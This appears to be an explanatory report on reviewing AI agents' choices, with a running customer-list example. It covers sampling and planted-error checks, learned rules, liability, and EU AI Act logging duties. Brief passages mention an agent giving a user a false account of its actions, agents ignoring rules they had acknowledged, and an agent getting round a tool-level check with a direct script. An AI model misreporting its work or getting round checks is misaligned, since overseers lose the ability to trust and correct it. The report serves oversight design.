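If 0.5% of choices are bad, the chances are:

| Choices checked | Reviewer notices every bad choice | Reviewer notices half of them |
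|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 22% |
| 300 | 78% | 53% |
| 600 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,200 | Over 99% | 95% |

So a random sample of 100 choices will include at least one bad choice 39% of the time. A reviewer who notices half of the bad choices, which is about average for the experiments above, will catch one only 22% of the time and would have to check 200 choices to have a 39% chance.

Suppose the reviewer checks 300 choices and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of choices were bad and the reviewer never missed one, a clean sample would occur only about 5% of the time. The firm can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the reviewer notices only half of the bad choices, the firm can be equally confident only that the rate is below 2%. If the reviewer notices 39% of them, the share that Dissanayake and colleagues measured, the limit is about 2.5%. For an agent that makes 10,000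 choices a year, those limits mean up to 100, 200 and 250 bad ones.

Finding no bad choices in a sample of 300 doesn't show that fewer than 0.5% of the agent's choices are bad. If the rate were exactly 0.5%, a perfect reviewer would still find nothing 22% of the time, and one who notices half of the bad choices would find nothing 47% of the time. A clean sample also doesn't limit the harm, because a single bad choice outside it could send a customer's address to a stranger. High-stakes actions therefore shouldn't depend on sampling.

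The calculation assumes that the reviewer samples choices. If they sample 300 merges that all came from one test for duplicates, they have checked only one choice. The result doesn't cover judgement calls that neither the agent nor the harness recorded, because the reviewer can't sample them. It also applies only to the period the sample came from, so the firm needs a new sample after the vendor updates the model.

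### Planted errors

The firm needs to know how often its reviewers notice bad choices before it can judge how much to trust a sample in which they found none. It can't rely on the reviewers' confidence, because people in both experiments were often sure of work they had misjudged. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call *canaries*, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's test of approval prompts worked in much the same way.

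For the customer list, a colleague could prepare a few false items, such as a merge of two different people or a note recording 50 archived customers when the list has 53. The method behind Who&When Pro is a good model because it starts from work known to be correct and changes one thing. The false items belong only in the reviewer's copy, not in the customer list or the audit log. The colleague keeps a separate record of them and removes them after the review so nobody acts on one by mistake.

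If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. If the reviewer then finds no bad choices in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the agent's rate of bad choices is about 1.7%. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and at 36% the limit rises to about 2.8%. If the reviewer instead finds 3 real bad choices among the 300, the best estimate at a 60% catch rate is that the sample contained 5.

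Planted errors can easily be too simple. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed one hidden error 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time, so a reviewer who catches every planted typing mistake may still miss most bad interpretations. The best planted errors are probably the firm's own past mistakes, with the names changed. Too many would distort the measurement, because people look harder when they expect to find something. But participants in the experiment improved in the second half, which suggests that reviewers may stay more alert if they occasionally learn that they missed a planted error.

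A reviewer who starts missing planted errors may need a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If the firm uses the scores to judge its staff, people will learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

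## Turning reviewed choices into rules

After the review, the sales manager can restore the customers the agent wrongly archived, but the agent will probably archive them again in November unless something else changes. A rule can prevent that, but a bad rule can do more harm than one bad choice because it gives the same wrong result every month without anyone having to choose again.

### From six restored customers to a rule

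Suppose a colleague in the sales team reviews the 50 archived customers. He restores 6, including customer 731, each time because the customer holds a live contract, and accepts the other 44. The manager can turn his verdicts into a rule as follows:

1. Group the verdicts by the question the agent had to answer. All 50 archivings depend on what counts as inactive, while the 90 merges depend on what counts as a duplicate.
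2. Separate the reversals from the acceptances, and sort the reversals by reason.
3. Draft a rule for one reason, with its scope and exceptions.
4. Replay the draft on past cases and compare the results with the verdicts.
5. Put the rule in force.
6. Watch what it blocks, and how often a person then lets the action through.
7. Narrow the rule or retire it when it misfires.

Her first draft is "never archive a customer with a live contract". She still has to define "live". The agent's decision note counted 12 archived customers with a current contract, because it relied on a tick-box in the customer database. Three of those contracts had ended in the summer, and nobody had cleared the box. The accounts system has the correct end dates, which show that 9 of the 50 had live contracts. A fuller draft could look like this:

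| Field | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Applies when | The accounts system shows a contract that hasn't ended |
| Blocks | Changing the customer's status to archived, with any tool |
| What the agent should do instead | Leave the customer active and list them for the manager |
| Exceptions | None yet |
| Reason | Renewal notices go only to active customers |
| Evidence | Six customers restored in October, with links to the log |
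| Owner and review date | The sales manager, April 2027 |

The harness replays the draft by applying it to all 50 customers as they stood on 5 October. It has to use the snapshot because some contracts may have started or ended since.

| | Rule holds back | Rule lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague restored the customer | 6 | 0 |
| Colleague accepted the archiving | 3 | 41 |

*Precision* is the share of the held-back cases that the reviewer had reversed, and *recall* is the share of the reviewer's reversals that the rule would have held back:

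$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{9} \approx 67\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{6} = 100\%.$$

The same replay can compare several drafts of the rule. A draft that used the tick-box would hold back 12 customers, and precision would fall to 50%. A draft that archived customers only after 24 months without an order would hold back 19. If those included 4 of the 6 restored customers, its precision would be 21% and its recall 67%.

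The 100% recall means little because the manager wrote the rule to fit those six cases. Replaying the rule on September's clean-up would be a fairer test. Recall also counts only the mistakes the colleague found. Because the rule held back only nine cases, its long-run precision could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

### A rule that is too wide, or a careless reviewer

The rule would have blocked nine archivings, and the colleague accepted three of them. If he had good reasons, the rule is too broad and needs an exception. If he never looked at those customers' contracts, the rule was right all nine times and he missed a third of the mistakes. Missing that many would be ordinary for a reviewer, judging by the experiments on finished work.

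The manager can't settle this from the numbers, so she has to open the three records. Suppose she finds that her colleague overlooked two of the contracts, and that the third customer has gone out of business, although its contract formally runs until December. She restores the first two customers and corrects the verdicts on them. The rule's precision is now 8 out of 9, and her colleague's catch rate is 6 out of 8. Narrowing the rule to match his original verdicts would have turned his two oversights into exceptions.

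### Testing for vagueness and side effects

A database query can apply the contract rule, but a rule like "don't archive customers we're still dealing with" needs a model to read each record. The coding tool Cursor uses a model to decide which of its agents' actions may run. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe testing for vague rules by running the same case several times. If the model allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the policy or the prompt was usually underspecified. The manager could try this on a customer who has no contract but has an open complaint. A split result would show that she needs to define "dealing with", though ten identical results wouldn't prove that the rule is clear.

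Gomes and McPeak built their tests from 6,122 labelled actions, taken from about 12 hours of their own developers' work. They added invented dangerous cases because real ones were too rare. When they changed the kinds of behaviour the policy covered, they also had to update the labels to avoid testing the new policy against old decisions.

A rule also needs testing on actions that should not trigger it. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, recommends trying a new rule on one change that breaks it, one similar change that is safe and one unrelated change. For the contract rule, the manager could try archiving customer 731, archiving a customer whose contract ended in the summer, and merging two duplicate records. Only the first should trigger the rule.

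### When a rule is worth writing

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice between fixed rules and case-by-case judgement. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes a rule, whose requirements lawmakers work out before people act, from a *standard*, whose requirements a court works out afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In these terms, the instruction "clean up the customer list" is a standard, and the manager's review determines what it required.

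A rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, but less to apply. It is therefore most useful when many similar cases will come up. If writing a rule costs $W$, and handling a case costs $a$ with the rule and $s$ without it, the rule saves effort once the number of cases $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{W}{s-a}.$$

Suppose the contract rule takes an hour to write and test. Judging a customer from scratch takes 5 minutes, and confirming one that the rule has held back takes 1 minute. The rule saves 4 minutes per case, so it makes up the hour after 15 cases, or in the second month at 9 cases a month. An exception for customers that have gone out of business might take 20 minutes to write and apply twice a year, so it would take two and a half years to make up that time. The manager would do better to let the rule hold those customers back and archive them herself.

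The formula leaves out the harm mistakes cause. A rule against emailing anyone who has asked the firm not to write is worth having even if it applies only once a year.

Rules need not be blunt, though people often object that they are. *General Characteristics of Rules*, a later encyclopedia entry (Kaplow, 2012), treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from when someone fills in the detail. The contract rule could have five exceptions and still be a rule, but each exception would add to the work of writing it.

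### Keeping decided cases as precedents

The manager can also keep decided cases as precedents. A precedent for the customer that went out of business would contain the record as it stood in October, the open question, her verdict and her reason. When a similar case comes up, the harness shows the precedent to the agent, which either follows it or writes a decision note explaining why the new case differs.

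Precedents suit rare or varied cases because nobody has to predict how far a decision should extend. But someone has to judge each time whether the new case is similar enough. Decision pins are precedents that software can run as tests. Mitsui gave the model the relevant pin directly, so the study didn't test whether a system could recognize that a new task raises a question that has already been decided.

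The manager can begin with precedents and write a rule once several of them agree. They then provide ready-made cases for the replay.

### Where a rule can live

The simplest place for a rule is the agent's instructions. The agent can then use the rule while planning and adapt it to cases the manager didn't foresee, but it can also ignore the rule. *Getting Better at Working With You* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents ignore such rules. The study used 19 tasks from one AI researcher's past work with coding agents, in which the researcher had repeatedly corrected the agent on matters such as leftover files. It tested whether six models followed those preferences when the task didn't mention them.

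| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by a memory program | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with automatic checks | 70.1% |

Agents often acknowledged a rule, or even repeated it in their plan, and then failed to follow it while working on the task. The checks helped by stopping the agent from finishing until it complied, but the run ended anyway after three more failed attempts. This limit is partly why the result was still well below 100%.

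Instructions may work better when they form part of a plan for the specific job. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) used a retrieval system to give a coding agent access to a team's recorded decisions, such as a requirement to log every data export. Compliance with those decisions rose from 46% to 95% across eight tasks. They work for the company that sells the system. The agent using it also wrote a detailed specification before coding, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the recorded decisions. The agent without the system missed some decisions that were visible in the code, which suggests that access to the information wasn't enough.

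The rule can also go into the instructions of a second model that reviews the work. Srikanth reports that OpenAI's code reviewer found 98% of the problems it was required to find when it had written rules, and 58.3% without them. OpenAI was testing its own product, and Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate but warns that broad rules easily produced unnecessary comments.

A check in the harness is the most reliable way to enforce a rule that software can test, as long as it covers every route to the result. If the manager attaches the contract rule only to the `archive_customer` tool, the agent can still archive customer 731 with a script that changes the status directly. The check should also return a message with what the agent should do instead. In Cursor, the agent receives an explanation of the blocking model's decision and can often find a safer way to continue. Gomes and McPeak report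 that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

Finally, a developer could train the model on reviewed choices. This might teach it a general habit, such as looking for contracts before archiving anyone, but it is a poor way to store one firm's definition of "inactive". The manager usually can't retrain a vendor's model. Even if she could, she would have no text to inspect and no simple way to withdraw the rule in April.

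### How TRACE turns corrections into checks

Zhou and colleagues built a system, TRACE, that writes rules and checks from a user's corrections. It works in five stages:

1. A small model reads each message from the user and looks for a correction. When it finds one, TRACE saves the original request, what the agent did and the state of its files.
2. The model extracts a short rule and the conditions under which it applies.
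3. It compares the new rule with the existing ones and decides how to combine them.
4. It writes a check. TRACE tests the check on a few standard inputs, then replays the mistake that led to the correction, and rejects the check if it fails either test.
5. In later tasks, TRACE gives the agent the rules that apply and runs their checks at set points, such as before a command or when the agent tries to finish. If a check fails, the agent sees why and has to try again.

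In the third stage, TRACE chooses one of five actions. The examples here apply them to the contract rule:

| Action | When TRACE uses it | Example of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The correction repeats an existing rule | "You archived another contract holder" |
| Update | It refines a rule | "Contract holders that have gone out of business are fine to archive" |
| Supersede | It contradicts a rule | "Archive contract holders too; renewals has its own list now" |
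| Split | It contains several preferences | "Keep contract holders, and ask before emailing anyone" |
| New | No existing rule covers it | "Keep the older address when two records differ" |

A rule's check can differ from what the user wanted. In one case, a user complained that the agent had left another log file behind after they had agreed it would clean up. TRACE extracted the rule "clean log files when a sub-project concludes", but the rule's check runs before every shell command and blocks those that match certain file-name patterns, such as a name ending in `_1234.log`. This stops the agent from creating such files at all, even if it would have deleted them later. The published patterns would also block `cat notes_2026.md`, which only reads a file, and would miss a leftover file called `debug.log`. Replaying the original mistake can't reveal these faults, but Srikanth's safe counterexample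 could catch the first two.

Zhou and colleagues tested TRACE with simulated users and four models. On one set of coding tasks, agents without memory broke the preference being tested every time. With TRACE, they broke it in 37.6% of new rounds from familiar scenarios and 2.0% of rounds from unfamiliar ones, and completed about as many tasks as before. Surprisingly, the rules worked better on unfamiliar scenarios, where the preferences may have been easier to check. On a second set, which tested memory, TRACE reduced violations from 100% to 60.5% on familiar kinds of task, but violations remained at 97.0% on unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to constraints that none of its rules covered.

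The simulated users were good at predicting when a real user would correct the agent, but their corrections captured the right preference in only 66.8% of cases. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how often TRACE mistakes an ordinary remark for a correction. They also stopped it from learning during the tests, so the results don't show how well it handles conflicts as rules accumulate.

### Learning rules from ordinary records

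TRACE learns only when a user objects. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) instead derives permissions from logs of normal work, much as earlier researchers did for other computer systems. The software monitors an agent during a trial period and groups similar tool calls. It then writes a policy for each tool that allows only the kinds of input, times of day and sequences of tools that occurred during the trial.

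They tried this on a research assistant and an IT support agent, using 60 harmless runs of each to learn the policies. In tests, the policies caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly blocked 8 of 80 harmless runs. Four of those 8 involved unusually long inputs or processing times. With only 10 runs to learn from, the policies for text inputs accepted almost anything. A sample policy in the paper is meant to limit an agent to text files in two folders, but the last part of its pattern matches a text file in any folder, provided the path has no spaces.

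The method also assumes that everything the agent did during the trial was legitimate. If the method learned from the October log before anyone reviewed it, archiving contract holders would count as normal behaviour. Even with a corrected log, such policies are better at catching strange inputs than bad interpretations, because a call to archive customer 731 looks like any other archive call.

Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, turns feedback on its reviews into candidate rules. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, by Michael Zhao, lists the feedback it uses as downvotes, replies and problems that human reviewers found but Bugbot missed. Bugbot tests the candidate rules on new work, activates those with enough support and disables those that draw consistently negative reactions. By the time of the announcement, users had switched the feature on in more than 110,000 code repositories,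 and Bugbot had generated over 44,000 rules. Developers now fix about 78% of the problems Bugbot reports, up from 52% in July 2025, but Zhao credits earlier experiments for that gain, so it isn't evidence that the learned rules work.

### Watching a rule in force

The manager can use a candidate stage like Bugbot's. In November, the harness records each item the contract rule would have stopped the agent from archiving, but lets the agent archive it anyway, and she compares the list with her review. Letting the agent go ahead is reasonable for archiving, which is easy to undo. A rule about emails should block from the first day, with a person able to release any it wrongly holds back.

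Once the rule is in force, its mistakes are harder to see, because when it stops the agent from archiving a customer, there is no changed record to review. The harness therefore has to list what it blocked. The rule's precision is the share of these blocks that the manager confirms were correct. Checking a random sample of the customers the agent was allowed to archive helps her estimate how many the rule should have blocked.

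### How rules go wrong

A log that records only reversals can make unreviewed choices look approved. If the colleague had reviewed only 20 of the 50 customers, the log would show the other 30 as accepted. GitHub's code reviewer now lets people close a comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). Without a reason, a closed comment could mean any of these. The customer list needs similar labels for customers that the reviewer restored, accepted after checking, or never opened. The replay should leave out any that nobody opened.

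A rule can also turn one reviewer's taste into the firm's policy. TRACE keeps a separate set of rules for each user, so it is meant to capture personal taste. In a sales team, though, the colleague might restore customers because he knows them, and the agent would then apply his preferences to everyone's accounts. A second person could judge a sample of the same cases without seeing his verdicts, and the rule's owner should approve the rule before it takes effect. Bugbot promotes rules automatically, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*. In the forum post *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, one user asks for a person to approve each learned rule first. The user's team keeps its own rules under version control, but the learned rules are stored separately and can duplicate or contradict the team's.

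Comparing the text of two rules is an unreliable way to find conflicts. Mitsui wrote rules to conflict with existing ones and asked two models to find the conflicts. One found 9 of 11 and the other found 5. Conflicts between rules with no words in common can be even harder to find. Suppose the manager later adds a rule to archive anyone who hasn't answered two letters. The rule doesn't mention contracts, but it would archive customer 731 if he hadn't replied. Rerunning the decided cases would reveal the conflict if one of them involves a contract holder who didn't answer two letters.

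A change in the business can also make a rule catch cases that its reason doesn't cover. Suppose that in 2027 the firm starts including a free three-year service contract with every order. Soon most inactive customers have a live contract, and the rule holds back 40 of the 50 customers the agent tries to archive. The manager archives 34 of them anyway, so the rule's precision has fallen to 15%. The recorded reason, that renewal notices go only to active customers, helps her fix the rule. The free contracts don't renew, so she can limit it to paid contracts.

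She should keep the old version and the dates when it applied, because earlier log entries refer to it. TRACE also keeps the rules it replaces, but if it replaces one by mistake, someone has to notice and restore the old rule by hand.

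## Using the record to assign responsibility

Suppose the agent merged the daughter's record into her mother's, and nobody notices until the daughter rings in late November. The firm had filed her boiler service contract under record 102, which the merge deleted, so she never got a renewal notice. The contract lapsed, the boiler broke down, and she paid €400 for a repair the contract would have covered. The manager can restore record 102 from a snapshot, but the daughter also wants her €400 back, and the firm has to work out who owes it to her.

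### Cause, breach and liability

Someone asking who was responsible may want to know what caused the loss, whether anyone broke a duty, or who has to answer for it and pay.

A log is most useful for establishing what caused the loss. It shows that the agent merged the two records because the name and phone number matched, and that the database then deleted record 102. But the daughter's record might also have survived if the manager had defined a duplicate, if the firm had required approval for merges, if the agent had asked first, or if the database had kept deleted records for a few months. Because the loss depended on all of these, tracing its causes gives the firm a list of candidates but doesn't establish which of them is responsible.

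The manager can test some of the candidates by replay. The harness runs the agent from the snapshot taken before the merges, several times with the original instruction and several times with a clearer one. If the two women's records stay separate only with the clearer instruction, the vague wording mattered. The test needs the same model version, which the vendor may have retired by November.

Deciding whether anyone broke a duty requires a standard from outside the log, such as a contract, a law or the firm's own rules. For example, a perfect log can show that nobody checked a merge of customers with different email addresses, but not whether somebody should have checked it.

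Who pays depends on the law and on contracts. The firm may owe the daughter €400 even if the agent's maker was at fault. It may then have to recover the money from the maker, whose contract may limit what it owes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists what accountability needs besides records: identifiable people or organisations, someone able to question them, and the possibility of consequences.

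### One merge, four parties

Nian and colleagues describe responsibility for an agent's action as a chain that runs from the user through the agent and its tools to the service that carries out the request. A log may show the end of the chain and omit the start. For the merge, a fairly complete log bears on four parties:

| Party | What counts against it | What counts in its favour | What the log doesn't show |
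|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, who gave the instruction | She didn't define a duplicate | The agent never asked her, and every call reported success | Whether anyone had taught her to write clearer instructions |
| The firm, which granted access | The agent could merge any of 1,200 records without approval | The harness took a snapshot first | Whether anyone had practised restoring a record |
| The maker of the agent | The agent treated a shared name and phone number as proof | The decision note disclosed this, and nobody read it for seven weeks | Whether the maker knew of similar mistakes |
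| The database service, which ran the deletion | It deleted record 102 at once | It did what an authorised account requested | What it had promised about recovery |

(The PocketOS deletion involved the same four roles, with the founder as both user and firm.)

A log entry of "No approval required" can make the firm look careless if it switched the approvals off, but it can count against the maker if the maker shipped the agent that way and didn't mention it in the manual. To tell these cases apart, the firm needs a record of who changed the settings, when and why.

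Ojewale and colleagues make a similar point with the example of an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version the customer was using, which instructions and settings were in force, and who had approved them. In many firms, that information is spread over configuration files, development tools and emails. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want firms to log approvals and exceptions, and the reasons for them, alongside technical events.

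### What the log leaves open

Reviewers can't tell from the log whether "same name and phone number" was a reasonable test for duplicates. Those who read it in November already know about the mother and daughter, which makes the mistake look more obvious than it was. To judge the manager fairly, they have to consider what she could have known on 5 October, when she saw 148 successful calls. The log also doesn't record what she meant by "clean up", and she may now remember her instruction in a way that suits her.

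The agent's own explanation of why it merged the records would be weak evidence. The model writes a new explanation from whatever remains of the conversation, and a question like "why did you ignore the different email addresses?" invites it to accept that it did. Replit's agent gave its user a false account. PocketOS's agent wrote a confession, but an agent has no money or job to lose by admitting fault, so its confession lacks part of what makes a person's persuasive. The manager can use the agent's answer as a lead and check it against the audit records.

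Entries written before the dispute are better evidence than later ones, particularly if something other than the agent wrote them. Sharif's draft standard for agent logs separates entries written before an action from those written afterwards. An entry written before the merge can show that a permission check came first, whereas a later entry is only a report that it did. The draft also calls for each log to record whether the agent or a separate program kept it.

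### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest logging and oversight duties for systems it classes as *high-risk*. The Act divides these duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the Act classed the customer-list agent as high-risk, the maker would be its provider and the firm its deployer.

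Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) discusses the Commission's guidelines on a different part of the Act, which define a deployer as whoever is responsible for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. A deployer doesn't need technical control of the system. A company that hires an advertising agency and leaves any use of AI to the agency isn't a deployer.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. It doesn't mention decision notes, rejected alternatives or protection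 against tampering.

**Override and reversal.** According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and to stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. The provider has to make this possible "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't mention snapshots or require every action to be reversible. For a system that ranks job applicants, reversing an output may just mean changing the ranking. If an agent has already sent the rejection letters, it is less clear what the provider would have to offer.

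**Keeping logs.** Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (reproduced from the Official Journal in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, 2024). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the party's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A firm whose logs are on the provider's servers should therefore agree in advance on who keeps them and how it can get a copy.

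Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart won't prove this. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what the reviewer may decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

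| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds that the duties haven't changed.

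### Which agents fall outside these duties

Most agents fall outside the Act's high-risk category, at least judging by their use alone. The National Law Review guide puts most AI in the minimal-risk category. Annex III's high-risk areas include hiring and managing workers, credit, life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. Cleaning up a customer list isn't among them, so the manager's firm would have no duty under Article 26 to keep the October log. Other laws and the firm's own contracts may still require it to do so.

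General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count a system as high-risk if the provider's documents and advertising describe it as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider whose advertisements show the agent choosing between job applicants couldn't avoid this by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms of service. Under this test, the provider of the manager's agent could have high-risk duties even though she uses it only to tidy records. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

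A firm can also make an agent high-risk by changing what it is used for. Under the draft, a firm that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that agents that supply data to a decision-making system count as part of it. If the firm later fed the cleaned list into a system that scores customers' credit, the list agent might then count as high-risk.

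### How stockbrokers keep records

The Act lets banks and other financial institutions keep their AI logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Some financial record-keeping rules are much more specific than Article 12. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how brokers keep electronic records. From 1997 they had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since an amendment in 2022, they may instead use a system that logs the time of every change and deletion and lets them re-create the original. Brokers must keep some ledgers for six years and order tickets for three.

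A companion rule, 17a-3, lists what an order ticket must contain, including the terms of the order, the account and the times. It also requires brokers to mark orders they placed using their own discretion, which is close to marking a judgement call. The mark lets a regulator separate trades the client requested from trades the broker chose, although it doesn't explain the choice. Article 12 doesn't require a similar mark on an agent's choices, but one would be easy to add.

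### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for AI safety, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability among ten principles for managing risk. They define it as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. They divide the work as follows:

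- **Developers** build the logging. It should capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and developers should give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts.
- **Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents** keeps their logs consistent with one another, including across organisations.

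For the customer list, the maker would have to provide decision notes, and the firm would have to turn them on, protect them and read them. This division seems sensible, because the firm can't log an alternative that the agent's software never exposes. But the auditability principle gives no task to the database service, whose own change history is the best check on the agent's log. The principles also aren't law, so the firm would have to write them into its contracts.

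Bengio and colleagues also want each agent to have its own identity. They cite the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites and argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user. The manager's agent works through her account, so the database lists her as the person who deleted record 102. If the agent had its own credentials and proof that it was acting on her behalf, investigators could separate its changes from hers.

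The current version of Sharif's IETF draft, the *Agent Audit Trail*, dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless something replaces it sooner. The IETF tells readers to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". The draft is also unreliable on the law. It gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties, and it places the six-month minimum in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It also describes Article 12 as requiring logs to follow recognised standards, but the official text doesn't require this. Adopting the format doesn't guarantee that a firm complies with the Act.

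### Personal data and surveillance

A log detailed enough to settle the daughter's complaint also contains a lot of information about her, her mother and the other customers. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can become a target for attackers.

Logs also expose staff to scrutiny. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented clinic where an assistant drafts doctors' notes and some patients miss follow-up care. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the clinic needs to know how often doctors accepted its drafts with few changes. A manager could use the same figures to identify doctors who seem careless. In the sales team, the log shows when the colleague reviewed the 50 archived customers, how long he took and which contracts he overlooked.

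If staff expect the firm to use such records against them, they may avoid writing down doubts or admitting mistakes, making the log less useful. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, but this notice doesn't limit how employers may use the log. The firm could let only a few people see reviewers' names and rule out using the log for performance reviews. Sharif recommends recording a role or pseudonym instead of a name, though in a sales team of four, everyone will know who it refers to. Someone also has to keep a list matching pseudonyms to people so that reviewers can still be held to account.

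The draft standard goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. The log stores their hashes instead, and any raw data goes in a separate system with its own access controls. For call 112, the log would contain a hash of the tool's arguments in place of the customer's number, so an investigator would need the other system to find out whom the agent archived. The hash gives the customer little privacy, because anyone who knows the format of the call can hash it for all 1,200 customers in under a second and see which result matches. Sharif's draft acknowledges that records can contain personal data even in hashed form.

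### Erasing part of a log

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as when a firm has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it for a legal claim. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for how long to keep logs. That minimum doesn't apply to the customer-list agent, so the firm has to justify its own retention period. If the daughter is claiming €400, the firm has a good reason to keep the entries about her merge until the claim is over. It has less reason to keep the other 1,198 customers' details for years in case one of them complains.

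Append-only storage makes erasure difficult, and removing an entry breaks a hash chain. In Sharif's draft, a *tombstone* replaces the entry and keeps its number, time and original digest but not its contents. Software that checks the chain compares the next entry with the stored digest and accepts the gap. Because reviewers can't see what was removed, a firm could abuse this by citing a customer's erasure request to remove an embarrassing entry, so somebody outside the team should confirm that the request exists.

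Another method is to encrypt each customer's details with a separate key before they enter the log. To erase a customer, the firm destroys the key. The encrypted text stays where it is, so the chain remains intact, but nobody can read it. This has several limits:

- Every copy of the key has to go, including copies in backups, and so do any readable exports of the log.
- The entry for the merge concerns both the mother and the daughter. If the two women's details share a key, erasing one erases both.
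- A decision note may mention a customer by name in a sentence that nobody thought to encrypt.
- The snapshots need the same treatment.
- Whether unreadable data counts as erased is a legal question, and better encryption doesn't answer it.

Destroying the key also makes the entry unusable as evidence. If the daughter asked the firm to erase her data and then claimed her €400, neither side could use the entry to show why the agent merged her record.

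### Who holds the evidence

In the dispute over the €400, the firm has the agent's log, the maker may have the model's inputs and outputs, and the database service has the record of the deletion, while the daughter has only a repair bill. The firm decides which entries to look for and how long to keep them, and it can let them expire before she learns they exist.

An outside custodian reduces this advantage if it holds a full copy of the log, not just digests like the accountant's. But the firm then has to trust another organisation with its customers' data. It also has to pay the custodian, which may make the custodian reluctant to side with the daughter.

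The SEC's rule offers a partial model. It requires a broker to name a senior executive or an outside party who has access to the electronic records and promises to hand them to regulators if the firm fails to. In the EU, Regulation 2026/1744 lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, order the companies it oversees to preserve data and explain their systems. Both arrangements serve regulators but do little for a customer with a €400 claim. She would probably benefit more from a clause in the service contract that requires the firm to preserve the relevant entries once she complains and to show them to an independent person both sides accept.
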